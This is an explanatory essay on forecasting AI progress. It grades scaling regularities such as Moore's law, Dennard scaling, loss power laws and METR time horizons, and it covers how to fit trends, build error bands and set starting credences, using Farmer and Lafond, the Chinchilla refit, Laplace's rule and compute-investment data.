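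Chipmakers treated Moore's law partly as a target, and nothing in physics sets its pace. From the 1990s, the industry published roadmaps of what each new generation of chips would require, so that suppliers of machines and materials could prepare. This helps explain how the trend survived several changes in technology. It also means the trend would have ended early if companies had stopped paying for it.

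Dennard scaling is a different kind of pattern. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the effect of dividing both a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor, k. The energy for each switch falls by a factor of k³, because it depends on the transistor's capacitance, which falls by a factor of k, and on the square of the voltage, which falls by a factor of k². The transistor can switch k times as fast, so its power falls by a factor of only k². Since k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, the heat per unit area stays the same. With k at about 1.4, each generation of chips could have twice as many transistors running 40% faster without getting hotter.

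The derivation requires the voltage to keep falling. A transistor switches on at a threshold voltage, and as engineers lower that threshold, the current that leaks when the transistor is off grows exponentially. By the mid-2000s the leakage was so large that they could hardly reduce the voltage further. If they had kept the voltage fixed and followed the rest of the recipe, heat per unit area would have doubled with each generation. Chipmakers largely stopped raising clock speeds, which have stayed at a few gigahertz, and put more processor cores on each chip instead.

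In 2003, someone projecting clock speeds from the record alone would have made a bad forecast despite having decades of good data. If they had known the derivation, they could have looked for a break in the right place by asking how much lower the voltage could go. The clock-speed trend had a better theory behind it than the growth in transistor counts, but it broke first. Transistor counts kept growing after clock speeds levelled off, because fitting more transistors on a chip doesn't require a lower voltage.

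### Why loss might follow a power law

Patel asked Amodei why scaling works in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* in 2023, and Amodei answered that we still don't know. He sketched the leading explanation for both Patel and Fridman, which is that the power law comes from the data. Language has a few very common patterns, such as basic grammar, and a long tail of rarer ones, such as how the themes of a paragraph fit together. A small model learns only the common patterns, and a larger one learns more of the tail. If the tail thins out smoothly, as a power law does, loss should fall smoothly too. Amodei told Fridman that this was "pure speculation".

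*The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025) compares a neural network to a telescope. A larger network resolves finer detail, and longer training is like a longer exposure. On this account, the power law should hold as long as the network has too few parameters to capture all the structure in the data. A follow-up, *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026), adds that the pattern ultimately comes from the data, but that only a well-designed model fully reveals it.

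In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) used a four-step argument to turn this general idea into a numerical prediction for the case where the amount of text is the bottleneck.

1. Tokens that are close together in a text are strongly correlated, and the correlation weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β).
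2. In a training text of P tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about 1/√P. The model can only learn from correlations that stand out from the noise, so the furthest distance it can use grows as P^(1/(2β)).
3. With more context, the next token becomes easier to predict. The uncertainty that further context could still remove falls as n^(−γ).
4. Putting the usable distance from step 2 into step 3 gives the loss:

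$$L(P) - L_\infty \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

Here L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited text. The team measured γ and β for two collections of text. For TinyStories, a set of short stories written by AI models, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, so the predicted exponent was 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or about 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was about 0.141. With ten times as much text, the part of the loss above L∞ should fall by about 35% for the stories and 28% for the articles. The team then trained models on different amounts of each text, and the losses fell at close to the predicted rates.

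This is progress since Amodei's remarks, because no one chose the exponent to fit the loss curve. But the test isn't completely independent. Counting every possible context is infeasible, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models. Also, those models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, whereas the largest models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once.

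There is also some evidence that the power law comes from elsewhere. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small models to predict the next point in random walks through a network of about 8,000 points joined at random by about 50,000 links. Neither the network nor the walks contain a power law, but the loss still followed one in both model size and data, and a power law fitted the loss better than an exponential curve did. Ordinary statistics explains part of this. Estimating the probability of each step just by counting leaves an excess error that shrinks in proportion to 1/D, where D is the amount of data, and 1/D is itself a power law.

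So power-law data can't be the only way to get power-law loss. It may still determine the exponent for real language, but researchers disagree about which property of the data matters. *Learning Curves Theory for Hierarchically Compositional Data with Power-Law Distributed Features* (Cagnetta et al., 2025) studies artificial languages built from grammatical rules, some much more common than others. The spread of rule frequencies affected the exponent when the task was to classify examples, but only the details of the curve when the task was to predict the next token. This counts against the simplest version of the long-tail explanation.

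If the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues is correct, it supports some counterfactuals. Different deep networks trained on the same text should improve at the same rate, even if some start from a better level. But the rate would change with the text, as it did between the stories and the articles, so a developer who switched to a different mixture of data could not rely on the old exponent. The trend could also break with the same text. In the Wikipedia articles, the correlations fall off at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the exponent should change once a model has enough data to use correlations over longer distances.

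The theory also wouldn't make the exponent a hard limit. Cagnetta and colleagues point to simple artificial languages where another kind of network learns faster. The theory doesn't cover the effect of model size, and even if it is right, developers may not find more text and a lower loss may not make a model more useful.

### From loss to tasks

Amodei told Patel that loss is sometimes predictable to several significant figures but specific abilities are very hard to predict. He compared this to the weather, where averages are easier to forecast than a particular day.

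*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related models' loss to their performance. As loss fell, performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the other 28, it got worse, changed direction, fluctuated heavily, showed no trend, or improved in a sudden jump.

Better models do better on more than 39% of the tasks, because that figure counts only the tasks that improved predictably. Some of the other 28 tasks also improved, but too noisily or suddenly for anyone to predict the result from smaller models. The figure is therefore stronger evidence against confident forecasts about single tasks than against progress.

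Small changes in method also affected which trends appeared. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found that three showed different trends in each. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in the other. The studies used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study seemed to show no trend only because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Even changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training sets looked better for a task.

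Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that the two studies may share unknown biases, and that better methods may make such forecasts more reliable. The models in one of the studies had at most a billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems. Still, Lourie and colleagues' findings fit Amodei's comparison with the weather. A time horizon summarises results on a couple of hundred tasks, so jumps and dips on single tasks can partly cancel out. Someone could reasonably be more confident about the average than about any single task.

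### Grading the four trends

| Test | Moore's law | Dennard scaling | Loss formula | Time-horizon trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | About 40-million-fold | Transistor sizes from several micrometres to under a tenth of one | About two-million-fold in model size in the 2020 study alone | From seconds in 2019 to 27 hours |
| Breadth | Many firms, one product | One family of transistors | Text, images, video, random walks | Mostly software; far shorter for operating a computer by sight |
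| Mechanism | Smaller parts, but nothing that fixes the pace | Derived from physics | Partial theories | None that gives the rate |
| Limits | Size of atoms, cost of factories | Leakage current | Loss can't fall below its floor | Unknown |
| Intervention | Survived new technologies, but the pace changed | Holds if voltage falls with size | Holds when researchers vary size and data; constants depend on method | Little direct evidence |
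| Human effort | Very high | Low for the relationship, high for the shrinking | Low for the relationship, high for the inputs | Very high |
| Grade | Strong regularity | Law under stated conditions | Strong regularity, close to a law in a fixed set-up | Moderate regularity |

The grade for the loss formula applies mainly to the general pattern of falling loss. Researchers choose a model's size and amount of data, so they have tested the relationship by intervening. Amodei also told Fridman that his colleagues had found similar patterns in images, video and mathematics. The exact equation deserves less confidence. Barkeshli and colleagues argue that the 2022 formula lacks theoretical support and often fits worse than other methods. They also define the loss at each size as the best result after trying various training settings, so even the relationship between size and loss assumes that engineers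 tune each model well.

The time-horizon trend gets the lowest grade despite its wide range. Nobody has derived its rate from anything else, and the length of the time horizon depends heavily on the type of task. The recent changes in the trend's doubling time could be accidents of METR's choice of tasks. The longer trend is unlikely to be an accident, because it has lasted since 2019 and many companies' models contributed to it.

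Like Moore's law, the growth in horizons depends on effort. Companies with a lot of money at stake will try hard to get round obstacles, but their effort could shrink if funding dried up or governments intervened. The pace has already changed once, with horizons doubling much faster from 2024 onwards than before. A forecaster who had treated the earlier rate as a law would have correctly predicted that horizons would keep growing but badly underestimated how fast.

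## Fitting the trend and projecting it with an error band

A forecaster who expects a trend to continue still has to estimate how far it will have gone by a given date and how wrong that estimate could be. Both depend on choices that are easy to make without noticing, starting with the scale of the chart's vertical axis.

### The scale

Test scores can't exceed 100%, so a straight line through them eventually fails. Suppose the best AI model scores 60% on a test one year and 75% the next. A line through those scores reaches 105% two years later. A common remedy is to plot log-odds. The odds of a correct answer are p/(1 − p), where p is the score as a fraction, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Here the odds doubled, from 1.5 to 3. If they keep doubling every year, the score rises to 86% and then 92%, and never reaches 100%.

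The scale also affects which gains look large. A rise from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to the log-odds, nearly as much as a rise from 10% to 20% (0.81) and far more than one from 10% to 12% (0.20). On the ordinary percentage scale, someone could easily dismiss the rise from 2% to 4% as noise because it is only two points.

Time horizons have no ceiling, so an ordinary logarithmic scale suits them, with one doubling as the unit. Lewis notes that METR's figures are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. That increase is larger in minutes than all the progress up to Opus 4.5, but it is only 1.3 doublings. A logarithmic scale also suits the measurement errors, which are often a factor of two in either direction. A band of one doubling either side of 100 hours runs from 50 to 200 hours, so it is symmetric in doublings but not in hours.

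### A line or a random walk

The simplest model of a trend is a straight line with independent errors:

$$y_t = y_0 + \mu t + e_t$$

Here y is the logarithm of the quantity, μ is its average change per year (the drift), and e is an error that affects one year's value only. A random walk with drift looks similar but starts each year from where the last one ended:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

In the random walk, the shock n shifts the level permanently, so shocks accumulate. Suppose a new AI model's horizon is one doubling above the trend. Under the line model, this is a fluke, and next year's forecast barely changes. Under the random walk, the forecasts for next year and all later years rise by a full doubling. A lucky mix of test tasks would act like a fluke, while a better training method would act more like a permanent shift because later models would use it too.

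Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used the random walk to forecast the costs of technologies, partly because its forecasts were more accurate on average, especially over short periods. The forecast for t years ahead is the latest value plus t times the average of the last m yearly changes. They also worked out how large the forecast's error should be.

1. Each future shock has variance K², where K is the volatility, or the typical size of a shock. The variances of independent shocks add up, so t years of shocks contribute tK².
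2. The estimated drift is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies the drift by t, which multiplies this variance by t² and gives t²K²/m.
3. The total is K² times A, where A = t + t²/m.
4. The forecaster doesn't know K and has to estimate it from the same m changes. The error divided by K√A therefore follows a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, not a normal distribution. Its fatter tails allow for the possibility that the past few years happened to be unusually calm.

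In a hypothetical example, a forecaster has six yearly changes in the time horizon. They average 2.5 doublings, with an estimated standard deviation, K, of 0.8 doublings. The forecast for two years ahead is 5 doublings, or 32-fold growth. A is 2 + 2²/6, or about 2.67, so the forecast's standard error, K√A, is about 1.31 doublings. With five degrees of freedom, the 80% prediction interval extends 1.48 standard errors either side of the forecast, from about 3.1 to 6.9 doublings, or 8-fold to 120-fold growth. The chance of fewer than 2.5 doublings, half the forecast, is about 6%.

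Treating K as the whole error, and the error as normal, gives an 80% interval of 4.0 to 6.0 doublings and about a one-in-a-thousand chance of less than half the expected growth.

### Testing the method on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula with hindcasts, which are forecasts made from a past date using only earlier data. They began with 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs showed a statistically significant fall. From every possible starting year, they used the last five yearly changes to forecast later years. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

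The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because successive shocks tended to go in the same direction, so they cancelled out less than independent shocks would. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter, θ, for this tendency and gave it the same value for every technology. They chose 0.63 because it matched the errors, so the good fit is partly a result of that choice, but this single value fit well at almost all 20 forecast distances. Estimating θ from the cost records gave only about 0.25, which is too low to explain the errors.

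Setting θ to 0.63 widens the 80% interval in the hypothetical example to about 2.7–7.3 doublings and raises the chance of less than half the expected growth to about 8%. These figures are rough because the corrected formula is an approximation that works poorly with only six past changes.

Faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves to this relationship. For a drift of 2.5 doublings a year, the curves give K values of about 1.1 and 1.9 doublings. Both are long extrapolations, because the fastest-improving technology in the data, DNA sequencing, halved in cost only about 1.2 times a year. Still, they suggest that a K of 0.8 estimated from a short record of very fast growth may reflect an unusually quiet period. With a K of 1.1, even the uncorrected interval runs from 2.4 to 7.6 doublings.

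The selection of the 53 technologies probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies whose costs fell significantly over the full record, which a forecaster in the middle of that record could not have seen. The 13 they dropped include crude oil, cane sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. The bias would come mainly from dropping technologies whose costs fell steadily for years and then climbed back. These would produce some of the largest errors relative to K, and the reversal would also make them more likely to fail the significance test. Dropping a technology that was merely noisy would matter less, because the formula would have given it a wide error band.

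As a check, Farmer and Lafond removed about half of the technologies at random, 10,000 times, and the errors grew in the same way. But every sample came from the same 53 technologies, so this check could not detect the bias. Hindcasts on all 66 would be a better test. Since only 13 technologies are missing, including them may not change the typical error much, but it could change the rare large errors. A 6% or 8% chance of a severe slowdown depends on those large errors.

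The 66 technologies were already a selected sample, because they came mostly from a database of cost records that researchers had found in published work, and people are more likely to publish the record of a technology that improved. AI time horizons also get attention because they have improved. A forecaster should therefore treat 8% as nearer the bottom of the plausible range than the middle.

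### Time or experience

Farmer and Lafond forecast changes in cost from elapsed time alone. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aeroplanes, proposed what is now called Wright's law, which says that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. This seems like a better basis for a forecast because production may be a cause of the falling cost.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey et al., 2017) compared Wright's law with projecting the trend over time on 51 of the 53 technologies. The Wright's law forecasts used the actual figures for future production, which no real forecaster has, yet they were only slightly better than the projections over time.

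This is because cumulative production usually grows at a nearly constant rate. In their data for solar panels, the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318 a year and the logarithm of the price fell by 0.121. Dividing the second number by the first gives 0.38, which is also the exponent they got by fitting Wright's law directly. It means that each doubling of production cut the price by about 23%. When production doubles the same number of times every year, "per year" and "per doubling" describe the same trend, so the data can't show which is right. According to Lafond and colleagues' error formula, Wright's law forecasts best when the growth of production has varied a lot, because a precise estimate of production's effect requires that variation.

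AI capability can also be fitted against compute instead of dates. That fit can be used to predict the effect of slower spending, but only if compute causes the gains. Some of the causation may run the other way, because better AI models bring in revenue that pays for more compute. An unconditional forecast would also require predicting compute, and the errors in that prediction would add to the forecast's other errors.

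### Four curves through the same data

So far the trend has been straight on a logarithmic scale. The 2026 reanalysis *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* tried other shapes on version 1.1 of METR's task suite. It used a statistical model from educational testing, in which each AI model has an ability and each task has a difficulty. Longer tasks are harder on average, but tasks of the same length can differ. Ability could then rise over time along one of four curves:

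- a straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon;
- a quadratic, which means growth that keeps accelerating;
- a power law, which can bend either way;
- an S-curve that levels off.

All four fitted about equally well. They disagreed about when the 50% horizon would reach a given length:

| Curve | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
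| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The line and the quadratic project dates ten months apart for a horizon of one month, and more than two and a half years apart for a horizon of 125 years. Each interval assumes that its own curve is correct, so none covers the risk of picking the wrong curve. Even if the curve is correct, its interval is too narrow, because the reanalysis treats the human completion times as exact. That may be the smaller problem, since ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the intervals on METR's horizons by only 14%.

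The reanalysis also included a curve that rises to infinity on a particular date. Fitting the curve to the data hardly moved the estimate of that date from the starting assumption. If a forecaster had reported the date with an interval, it would have looked like a finding even though the data had contributed almost nothing to it.

A METR researcher replied that the measurements go back to 2019, and that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit the whole period best. When the reanalysis added the older models, the four curves still fitted about equally well, but all of them fitted poorly around a visible kink in the data. Older data can therefore rule out some shapes only if growth followed one smooth curve throughout.

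### Uncertainty in the latest measurement

Any projection also depends on the measurements, and the newest models are the hardest to measure. METR's note on its modelling assumptions reports that Claude Opus 4.6 failed some tasks that take a human less than 15 minutes. When METR changed those failures to successes, the model's estimated horizon oddly fell from 12 hours to 9.

The horizon fell because the S-shaped curve has a single slope for all task lengths. A few failures on very easy tasks had made that slope shallow, so the curve reached 50% at a longer task length. The suite had no tasks over 30 hours that could have corrected this. Without the easy failures, the curve dropped more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

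METR tried about a dozen other ways of relating success to task length. For Opus 4.6, the results varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Excluding the roughly 15% of tasks whose text is public cut the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on the public RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on those problems. METR concluded that most reasonable alternatives stay within its published intervals, and that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of formula.

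Estimates of the 80% horizon are less settled. According to the reanalysis, the chance of success is lower on a randomly chosen task than on a typical one, because very hard tasks lower the average more than very easy ones raise it. Its straight-line fit projects an 80% horizon of 125 years in December 2032 for typical tasks and in August 2034 for random ones. But a statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis had counted errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty.

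An error in the latest point has a large effect on a random-walk forecast. The average of the m past changes is the last value minus the first, divided by m, so the last value enters the forecast twice, as the starting point and as part of the drift. In a forecast t steps ahead, an error in it is multiplied by 1 + t/m. The difference between 12 hours and 7 hours 11 minutes is 0.74 doublings, and in the invented case it would change the two-year forecast by about one doubling. A straight line fitted to the same seven points would change by only half a doubling, because it gives the earlier points more weight.

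The random walk may therefore be the better model of AI progress while fitting METR's measurement errors poorly. A forecast can include both permanent shocks to the true level and temporary errors in each measurement, but with so few record-setting AI models, it's hard to estimate how large each is.

### Which years to fit

METR estimates that AI time horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At those rates, a time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 would grow to about 360, 1,300 or 8,000 hours two years later. The choice of starting year changes the forecast about 22-fold, more than most error bands would suggest. METR gave a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023. That interval reflects the uncertainty in estimating the past rate from the tasks and models measured, and doesn't account for the rate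 changing again.

A short window adapts to a change sooner but leaves less data. In the invented case, using only the last three changes, with the same drift and K, would widen the 80% interval from 3.1–6.9 doublings to 2.2–7.8. Farmer and Lafond's errors kept shrinking as they lengthened the window from 4 changes to 16, so the longest available record works best for an average technology. But a fall of more than half in the doubling time is specific evidence that the old rate no longer applies. That evidence is a bit weaker than it looks, because people chose 2024 as the starting year after seeing the chart bend there.

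Lewis argues that the bend could come from the tests. The easiest quarter of METR's tasks are very short software actions, and most of the rest come from a separate set of longer tasks. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady progress would look faster once models reached them. The leading models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones at about the time the trend steepened. Growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index also sped up in 2024, but Lewis found a similar change in its tests. Those released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. He calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive.

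This dispute matters much less for forecasting METR's own measure than for inferring that AI research itself sped up in 2024 and could slow down again. Future models will be tested on long tasks, so the recent rate is the relevant one for the forecast whether models began to improve faster or the test began to measure their progress better.

There may also have been a more recent break. According to EconoTimes, METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's internal index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, though the cause is uncertain. A forecaster who shortens the window after every apparent break will soon have almost no data. It's usually better to keep both a fast and a slow rate in the forecast and adjust their weights as new results arrive.

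### The Chinchilla formula's error bands

A narrow interval can be wrong, as happened with the loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. Their parametric fit put the exponent a = β/(α + β), which relates the best model size to compute, between 0.454 and 0.455.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data for about 240 of the models from a published chart, by reading each point's position and converting its colour into a loss. They then refitted the formula:

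| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E (loss of an ideal model) | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| α (exponent for model size) | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β (exponent for data) | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| a | 0.454 | 0.513 |
| Width of the interval for a | 0.001 | about 0.05 |

The new interval is about 50 times as wide as the original one. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would have taken roughly 600,000 training runs, but the original team had fewer than 500.

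One of the 2022 paper's lead authors later confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early because the team had averaged the errors over all the models instead of adding them up. The program looked for the constants that gave the smallest error, and averaging made the numbers so small that it stopped before finding them. To get the interval, the team had refitted the formula to many random resamples of the data (bootstrapping). The program stopped early on those too, so the constants hardly moved from their starting values and the results looked almost identical.

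*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data again with a more precise method and got an interval about 0.045 wide. It also reproduced the narrow interval by starting each refit from the finished fit, a common shortcut. The practical advice from 2022 still holds, because *a* is still close to one half. The uncorrected fit had contradicted that advice by implying about 70 tokens of text per parameter, whereas the corrected fit implies 20, the ratio Chinchilla used.

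At a hundred times Chinchilla's compute (700 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens), the original constants predict a loss of 1.81 and the corrected ones predict 1.89. That gap is about 4%, but the loss question for 2028 allows an error of only 1%, so the answer could depend on how carefully someone ran the fitting program.

Better fitting doesn't remove all the ambiguity. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for sets of constants that fit the same training runs almost equally well but give very different predictions. On one artificial data set, two fits scored within 1% of the best possible, but when projected to 300 times the compute of the largest run, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed 75-fold. On four real data sets, the estimates from fits at least as good as the standard method's differed by between 14-fold and 146-fold. Some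 of that spread arose because the standard method didn't find the best fit, and its fitting error was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible.

Those ratios matter less for forecasting loss, because the curve is very flat at this scale. On the corrected constants, a hundredfold increase in compute from Chinchilla's level lowers the loss by only about 4%, so a small difference in predicted loss corresponds to a huge difference in compute. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the predictions of all the near-best fits. This is a useful check, but the resulting range isn't a prediction interval, because it has no stated probability of containing the outcome.

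### Averaging over curves

When several curves fit about equally well, a forecaster can give each one a weight and average the probabilities they imply. Each weight is the forecaster's credence that the curve is the right one, so the weights should add up to 1. The forecaster should average probabilities rather than predicted dates, because a curve that levels off may never reach the level in question and so have no date.

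Judging roughly from the intervals in the reanalysis, the probability that the 50% horizon reaches 125 years by the end of 2030 is about 0.85 on the quadratic, 0.66 on the power law, and close to zero on the line and the S-curve. Weighting the four curves equally gives (0.85 + 0.66 + 0 + 0)/4, or about 0.38. That is a sensible credence for someone who has no reason to prefer one curve, even though none of the four gives a probability near it.

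The weights can take fit into account, but a mechanical formula can go wrong. In the reanalysis, the curves' scores for predicting held-out data differed by at most about 6 points on a logarithmic scale. A formula that took a 6-point lead at face value would give the better curve odds of about 400 to 1. But the scores are estimates with errors, and the reanalysis doesn't treat the gap as a real difference. With evidence this weak, the weights have to come mostly from what the forecaster believed before seeing the fit.

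Averaging can change a forecast a lot, especially its pessimistic end. Suppose the forecaster in the invented case gives a weight of 0.6 to the original model (5 doublings in two years), 0.3 to a return to the pre-2024 rate (3.7 doublings), and 0.1 to a near-stall (1 doubling), with the same error band around each forecast as before. The chance of fewer than 2.5 doublings is then 0.6 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.85, or about 18%, three times the original 6%. Nearly half of that 18% comes from the near-stall, despite its small weight. The 80% interval moves from 3.1–6.9 doublings to about 1.5–6.5.

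## Setting a starting credence that the trend will hold

An error band shows how far growth has strayed from the trend in the past, but the forecaster still has to judge whether the causes of that growth will last. It helps to start with the trend's age, the one fact available for every trend, and then add evidence about similar forecasts, the inputs to growth and expert opinion.

### What age alone supports

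Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that an unbroken run will continue. After n successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial will also succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Norton recounts that Laplace applied the formula to 5,000 years of sunrises and expressed the result as a bet.

For a trend that has held for six years, the rule gives a 7/8 chance that it will hold for a seventh. If it does, the chance of an eighth is 8/9, and so on. The chance of four more years is therefore 7/8 × 8/9 × 9/10 × 10/11 = 7/11, or 64%. Counting in months instead of years gives 73/121, or 60%.

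The answers differ because Laplace assumed that, before any trials, every success rate per trial is equally likely. As Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, explain, that assumption changes with the unit. Before any data come in, someone counting years gives a new trend a 1 in 11 chance of lasting ten years, and someone counting months gives it 1 in 121. Their remedy is to make the unit infinitely small. After T years without a break, the chance of another t years without one is then

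$$\frac{1}{1 + t/T}$$

which is 6/10 in this case. If S breaks have occurred in a fixed period of T years, the chance of no further break is that fraction raised to the power S + 1.

The physicist J. Richard Gott reached the same 6/10 in a different way. If we look at a trend at no special moment, we are equally likely to be at any point in its lifetime. There is then a 60% chance that we are in the first 60% of it, which would give a six-year-old trend at least four more years. Gott's 95% interval for the time remaining runs from 1/39 of the trend's present age to 39 times that age, which here is eight weeks to 234 years.

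Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that this reasoning works only when we don't know the age. Once we know it, we should start with what we already believed about total lifetimes and rule out any shorter than the present age. That gives Gott's formula only if our beliefs favour no particular time scale, and our beliefs about dogs clearly do favour one. In 1999 Caves offered Gott $1,000 bets, at two to one in Gott's favour, that each of six dogs over ten years old would die before doubling its age. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six.

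Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, reply that Gott never meant his argument for cases where we know about lifetimes. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and sees two, one that has been spouting for minutes and another that has been spouting for years. It would be odd for the visitor not to expect the second to last longer. But Caves also accepts the formula when no time scale is identifiable, so the remaining dispute is mostly about how often that happens. AI trends do have identifiable time scales, such as the time it takes to build a data centre, so knowledge about what causes these trends should soon outweigh how long they have lasted.

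Laplace's rule can also be too pessimistic. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that it gives an unprecedented event a 50% chance of happening in the first period, which is usually too high. On the other hand, Sevilla and Erdil's version assumes a constant risk of a break, while exponential growth may become more likely to break as it approaches physical or financial limits.

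The forecaster also has to decide which pattern's duration to use in the formula. The capability question for 2028 looks about two years ahead. METR's horizons have been growing for nearly eight years, so the formula gives an 8/10 chance that they will keep growing. Counting the change of pace in 2024 as one break gives a chance of (8/10)², or 64%, that the pace won't change again in either direction. But the question requires a doubling time of 150 days or less, and horizons have grown that fast for only about three years, so the formula gives a 3/5, or 60%, chance that they will continue to do so.

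### Whether to damp the trend

Forecasters of sales and economic statistics often assume that a trend will fade. In a damped trend, they multiply each period's growth by a number φ between 0 and 1 to get the next period's growth. If growth was 10 units a period and φ is 0.9, the forecast adds 9 units, then 8.1, then about 7.3.

Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested damping on 1,001 business, economic and population series. Compared with a straight-line trend, it cut the average error from 18.1% to 16.2%, and the gain was larger at long range. The median error fell only from 8.8% to 8.4%, so much of the benefit came from avoiding very large misses. Gardner, who co-invented the method, reports in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend* (2015) that automatic fitting damped 84% of 3,003 series from a later competition. He also cites Steven Schnaars's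 review of 30 years of forecasts for new technologies and markets, in which projections of accelerating growth produced the largest errors.

That last finding seems directly relevant to AI, but the rest may not carry over. Most of the yearly series in a smaller sample that Gardner and McKenzie examined had strong trends. The fitting damped only about a fifth of them, and accuracy barely changed. Gardner himself warns that the method may forecast too little growth for such series. Energy forecasts have usually underestimated progress, and damping would have made those forecasts worse. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked forecasts against 2019 costs and found that every method had underestimated progress in almost every technology. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*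 reports a similar bias against renewables in traditional energy models.

So for AI, damping is more useful as a stress test than as a default. Horizons that double every 110 days grow by 3.3 doublings a year. If that rate shrank by 10% each year, the doubling time would average about 129 days over 2027 and 2028, and the answer to the capability question would still be "yes". With a 20% annual reduction, it would average about 153 days and the answer would be "no". The answer stays "yes" as long as the rate shrinks by no more than about 19% a year.

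### The inputs that must keep growing

A forecaster who wants a stronger argument than the trend's age or an analogy has to examine the inputs the trend depends on. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from 2024, was an early attempt. It considered four possible bottlenecks, which The Decoder lists as electricity, chip production, data and the unavoidable delays in moving signals between chips. Epoch concluded that by 2030 a developer could train a model with about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, with electricity and chips as the tightest limits.

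That study largely set aside the question of who would pay, but its 2025 successor, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, gives it more attention. *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will need 1,000 times the compute of the largest models when it was written, and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Epoch thought this investment could be justified if AI automates a significant share of economic tasks. If the 2025 baseline is Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, the two studies' compute projections for 2030 agree to within about a factor of three.

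Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. The threshold in the input question for 2028 is 1.5 times the 2026 total, or about $1.1 trillion, which would take growth of only 22% a year. But the companies' guidance leaves roughly $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, so spending may hardly rise from the third. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, which suggests that the constraint is supply rather than willingness to spend.

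High spending is also some evidence that well-informed people expect progress. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, caution that the firms that invest the most are often the ones making the boldest predictions, so their spending doesn't independently confirm those predictions.

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Compute spending at leading developers has been growing faster than this supply, at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

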